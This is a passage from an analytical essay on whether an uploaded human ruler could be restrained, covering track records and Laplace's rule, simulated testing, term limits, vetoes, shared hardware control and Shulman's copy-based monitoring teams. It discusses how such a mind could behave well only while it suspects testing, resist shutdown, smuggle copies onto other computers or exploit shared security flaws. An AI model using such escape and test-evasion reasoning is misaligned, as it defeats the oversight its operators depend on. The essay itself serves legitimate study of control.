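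Careful selection works only if the people choosing control the technology and want a ruler who will limit herself. A company that paid for the first upload might prefer someone loyal to the company. Candidates who want power also have a reason to seem modest until they get it. Even so, careful selection at least avoids giving power to whoever is willing to break the rules to get it.

### What record would justify trust

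The mathematician Laplace proposed a simple rule for judging a clean record, which Ord explains. Suppose that at the outset every possible failure rate seems equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the chance of failure next time is

1 / (n + 2)

If Newburgh, the resignation of 1783 and the retirement of 1797 count as three successes for Washington, Laplace's rule of succession gives a one in five chance that he would have failed a fourth test. Reducing the risk to 1% would take 98 successes, and no ruler has had that many chances to give up power. The rule leaves out everything else people knew about Washington, so his real risk may have been much lower, but it shows how little a short record proves without other evidence.

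Testers could give an upload a much longer record. Shulman describes putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observing their software directly. By Laplace's rule, 998 successes would lower the risk to 0.1%. Testers could let a copy govern a simulated country for fifty years, which would take 18 days if she ran a thousand times faster than a biological human.

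A record of restraint in tests would still be weaker evidence than it looked. Running the same copy through the same situation a thousand times is closer to one trial than to a thousand, so the situations would have to differ in ways that could change her choice. An upload might also suspect that she was being tested. If she can't tell tests from reality, she has a reason to behave well in both. She loses that reason once she has good evidence that her power is real, such as control of the machines her testers would need to shut her down.

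After the long simulation ends, the testers could appoint the copy who had ruled for fifty years, but she would soon discover that her country had been fake. They could instead appoint a fresh copy, but that copy would have none of the experience. If uploads are conscious, the tests would also mean deceiving, and perhaps deleting, many people.

A good record from biological life is also limited as evidence of how an upload would behave, because her conditions would be so different. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded human as being in a unique and extreme state, and assumes she could modify herself. She might then be tempted to delete her own scruples, a temptation no elected official has had to resist.

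### Limits set in advance

Because any record leaves some doubt, an upload's restraint would be safer if other people could enforce it. Before giving her any computers, they could require her to accept a fixed term, a maximum number of copies and a maximum speed, much as the Romans set limits on dictators in advance and constitutions do for presidents. The strongest version would end her power unless others renewed it, for example by requiring a new authorisation every week to keep her computers running. She would then have to act to stay in power, like a president who has lost an election.

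Hanson suggests in *Shulman On Superorgs* that uploads could agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. A new copy would start with certain resources and accept that her life would end when she could no longer pay for it. He was writing about workers in an economy with secure property rights, so somebody else would enforce the agreement. An uploaded ruler might control the courts that would enforce hers, and presidents have often persuaded courts to reinterpret term limits so that they could stay in office.

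The comparison with Rome also fails because uploads could think much faster than humans. A Roman dictator had only six months to win over an army, but an upload running a thousand times faster would have 500 subjective years in the same period. A term limit for an upload would therefore have to count subjective time or be combined with a limit on her speed.

### Vetoes held by others

Another possibility is to give other people a veto. The Roman tribunes had one, and Chile's commanders in effect had one when they stopped Pinochet in 1988. Suppose an upload needs four people to agree before she can remove a limit, and each has a 30% chance of giving in. If they decide independently, all four will give in about 0.8% of the time.

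But she can keep asking, and if she tries once a year and the odds never change, she has a 56% chance of succeeding within a century. Pinochet was 72 and had one night to persuade his commanders. An upload could wait for stubborn veto holders to retire or die, then try to influence who replaced them. Veto holders who were also uploads wouldn't age, but they would need the same vetting as the ruler.

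Differences in speed would also make the veto harder to maintain. If biological humans took a week to consider a request, an upload running a thousand times faster would wait 19 subjective years for an answer. In an emergency, she could argue, perhaps truthfully, that there was no time to ask them.

### Shared control of the hardware

Several organisations could share control of the computers an upload runs on. The upload could then rule only while enough of them cooperated, much as a king depends on his soldiers. Suppose any three of five organisations can shut her down, and each has an 80% chance of acting if she breaks a limit. If they decide independently, at least three will act about 94% of the time.

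The upload also needs protection from the organisations, because she will resist removal if it could mean deletion. If each organisation has a 5% chance of trying to shut her down without good reason, the chance that at least three do so together is about 0.1%. If one organisation could shut her down alone, she would be easier to stop, but the chance of a wrongful shutdown would rise to about 23%.

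A king whose soldiers desert him has no spare army, but an upload can escape this kind of dependence by smuggling one copy of herself onto other computers, where she can run without the organisations' permission. Shared control would therefore have to cover almost every computer powerful enough to run her. It would also fail if the five organisations all used the same security software and she found a flaw in it.

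### Cooperation among copies

Shulman proposes a government staffed by copies who are repeatedly reset to a saved state. Such a government could enforce a liberal democratic constitution, but he warns that it could equally enforce permanent totalitarianism.

The Janissaries are a rough parallel. Ottoman sultans took Christian boys from their families and raised them to be soldiers loyal to the throne. Over the generations the Janissaries acquired families, trades and political interests, and they overthrew several sultans. Copies who returned to a saved state after every shift would never acquire such interests. But resetting them would also remove a check on the ruler, because soldiers who can change their minds can turn against a tyrant. Whoever controlled the saved state would decide whether the copies were loyal to the constitution or to one person, and every copy would share any flaw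 in that state.

Shulman's method for enforcing treaties is a more promising restraint, because it doesn't rely on one group's loyalty. Two governments that distrust each other would form monitoring teams, with copies from both sides running inside a program that everyone could inspect. Each team member could independently warn the world of a violation. Messages would be short and public, so nobody could hide secrets in them. The teams would regularly return to a saved state, so neither side could use what the teams had learned to plan an attack.

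After a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly inspected each other's missile sites. Their inspectors remembered what they saw, so each government had reason to limit where they went, whereas monitors who forgot everything except violations could go almost anywhere. But both superpowers remained independent and could leave the treaty, while Shulman thinks monitoring teams could grow into a single world order, which might be impossible to leave. The method also needs at least two sides, so an upload who already controlled everything would have no rival to form a joint team with.

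Hanson doubts that copies would share values as much as Shulman expects. He argues that shared values are common in small groups but much less so in large ones, both in nature and in human organisations, and that even people with identical values can coordinate badly. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. Constant resetting would also reduce innovation, and a single version used for every job might do each one worse than a specialist would. A government that wanted more skilful police would therefore be tempted to reset them less often, which would give their loyalties more time to change.
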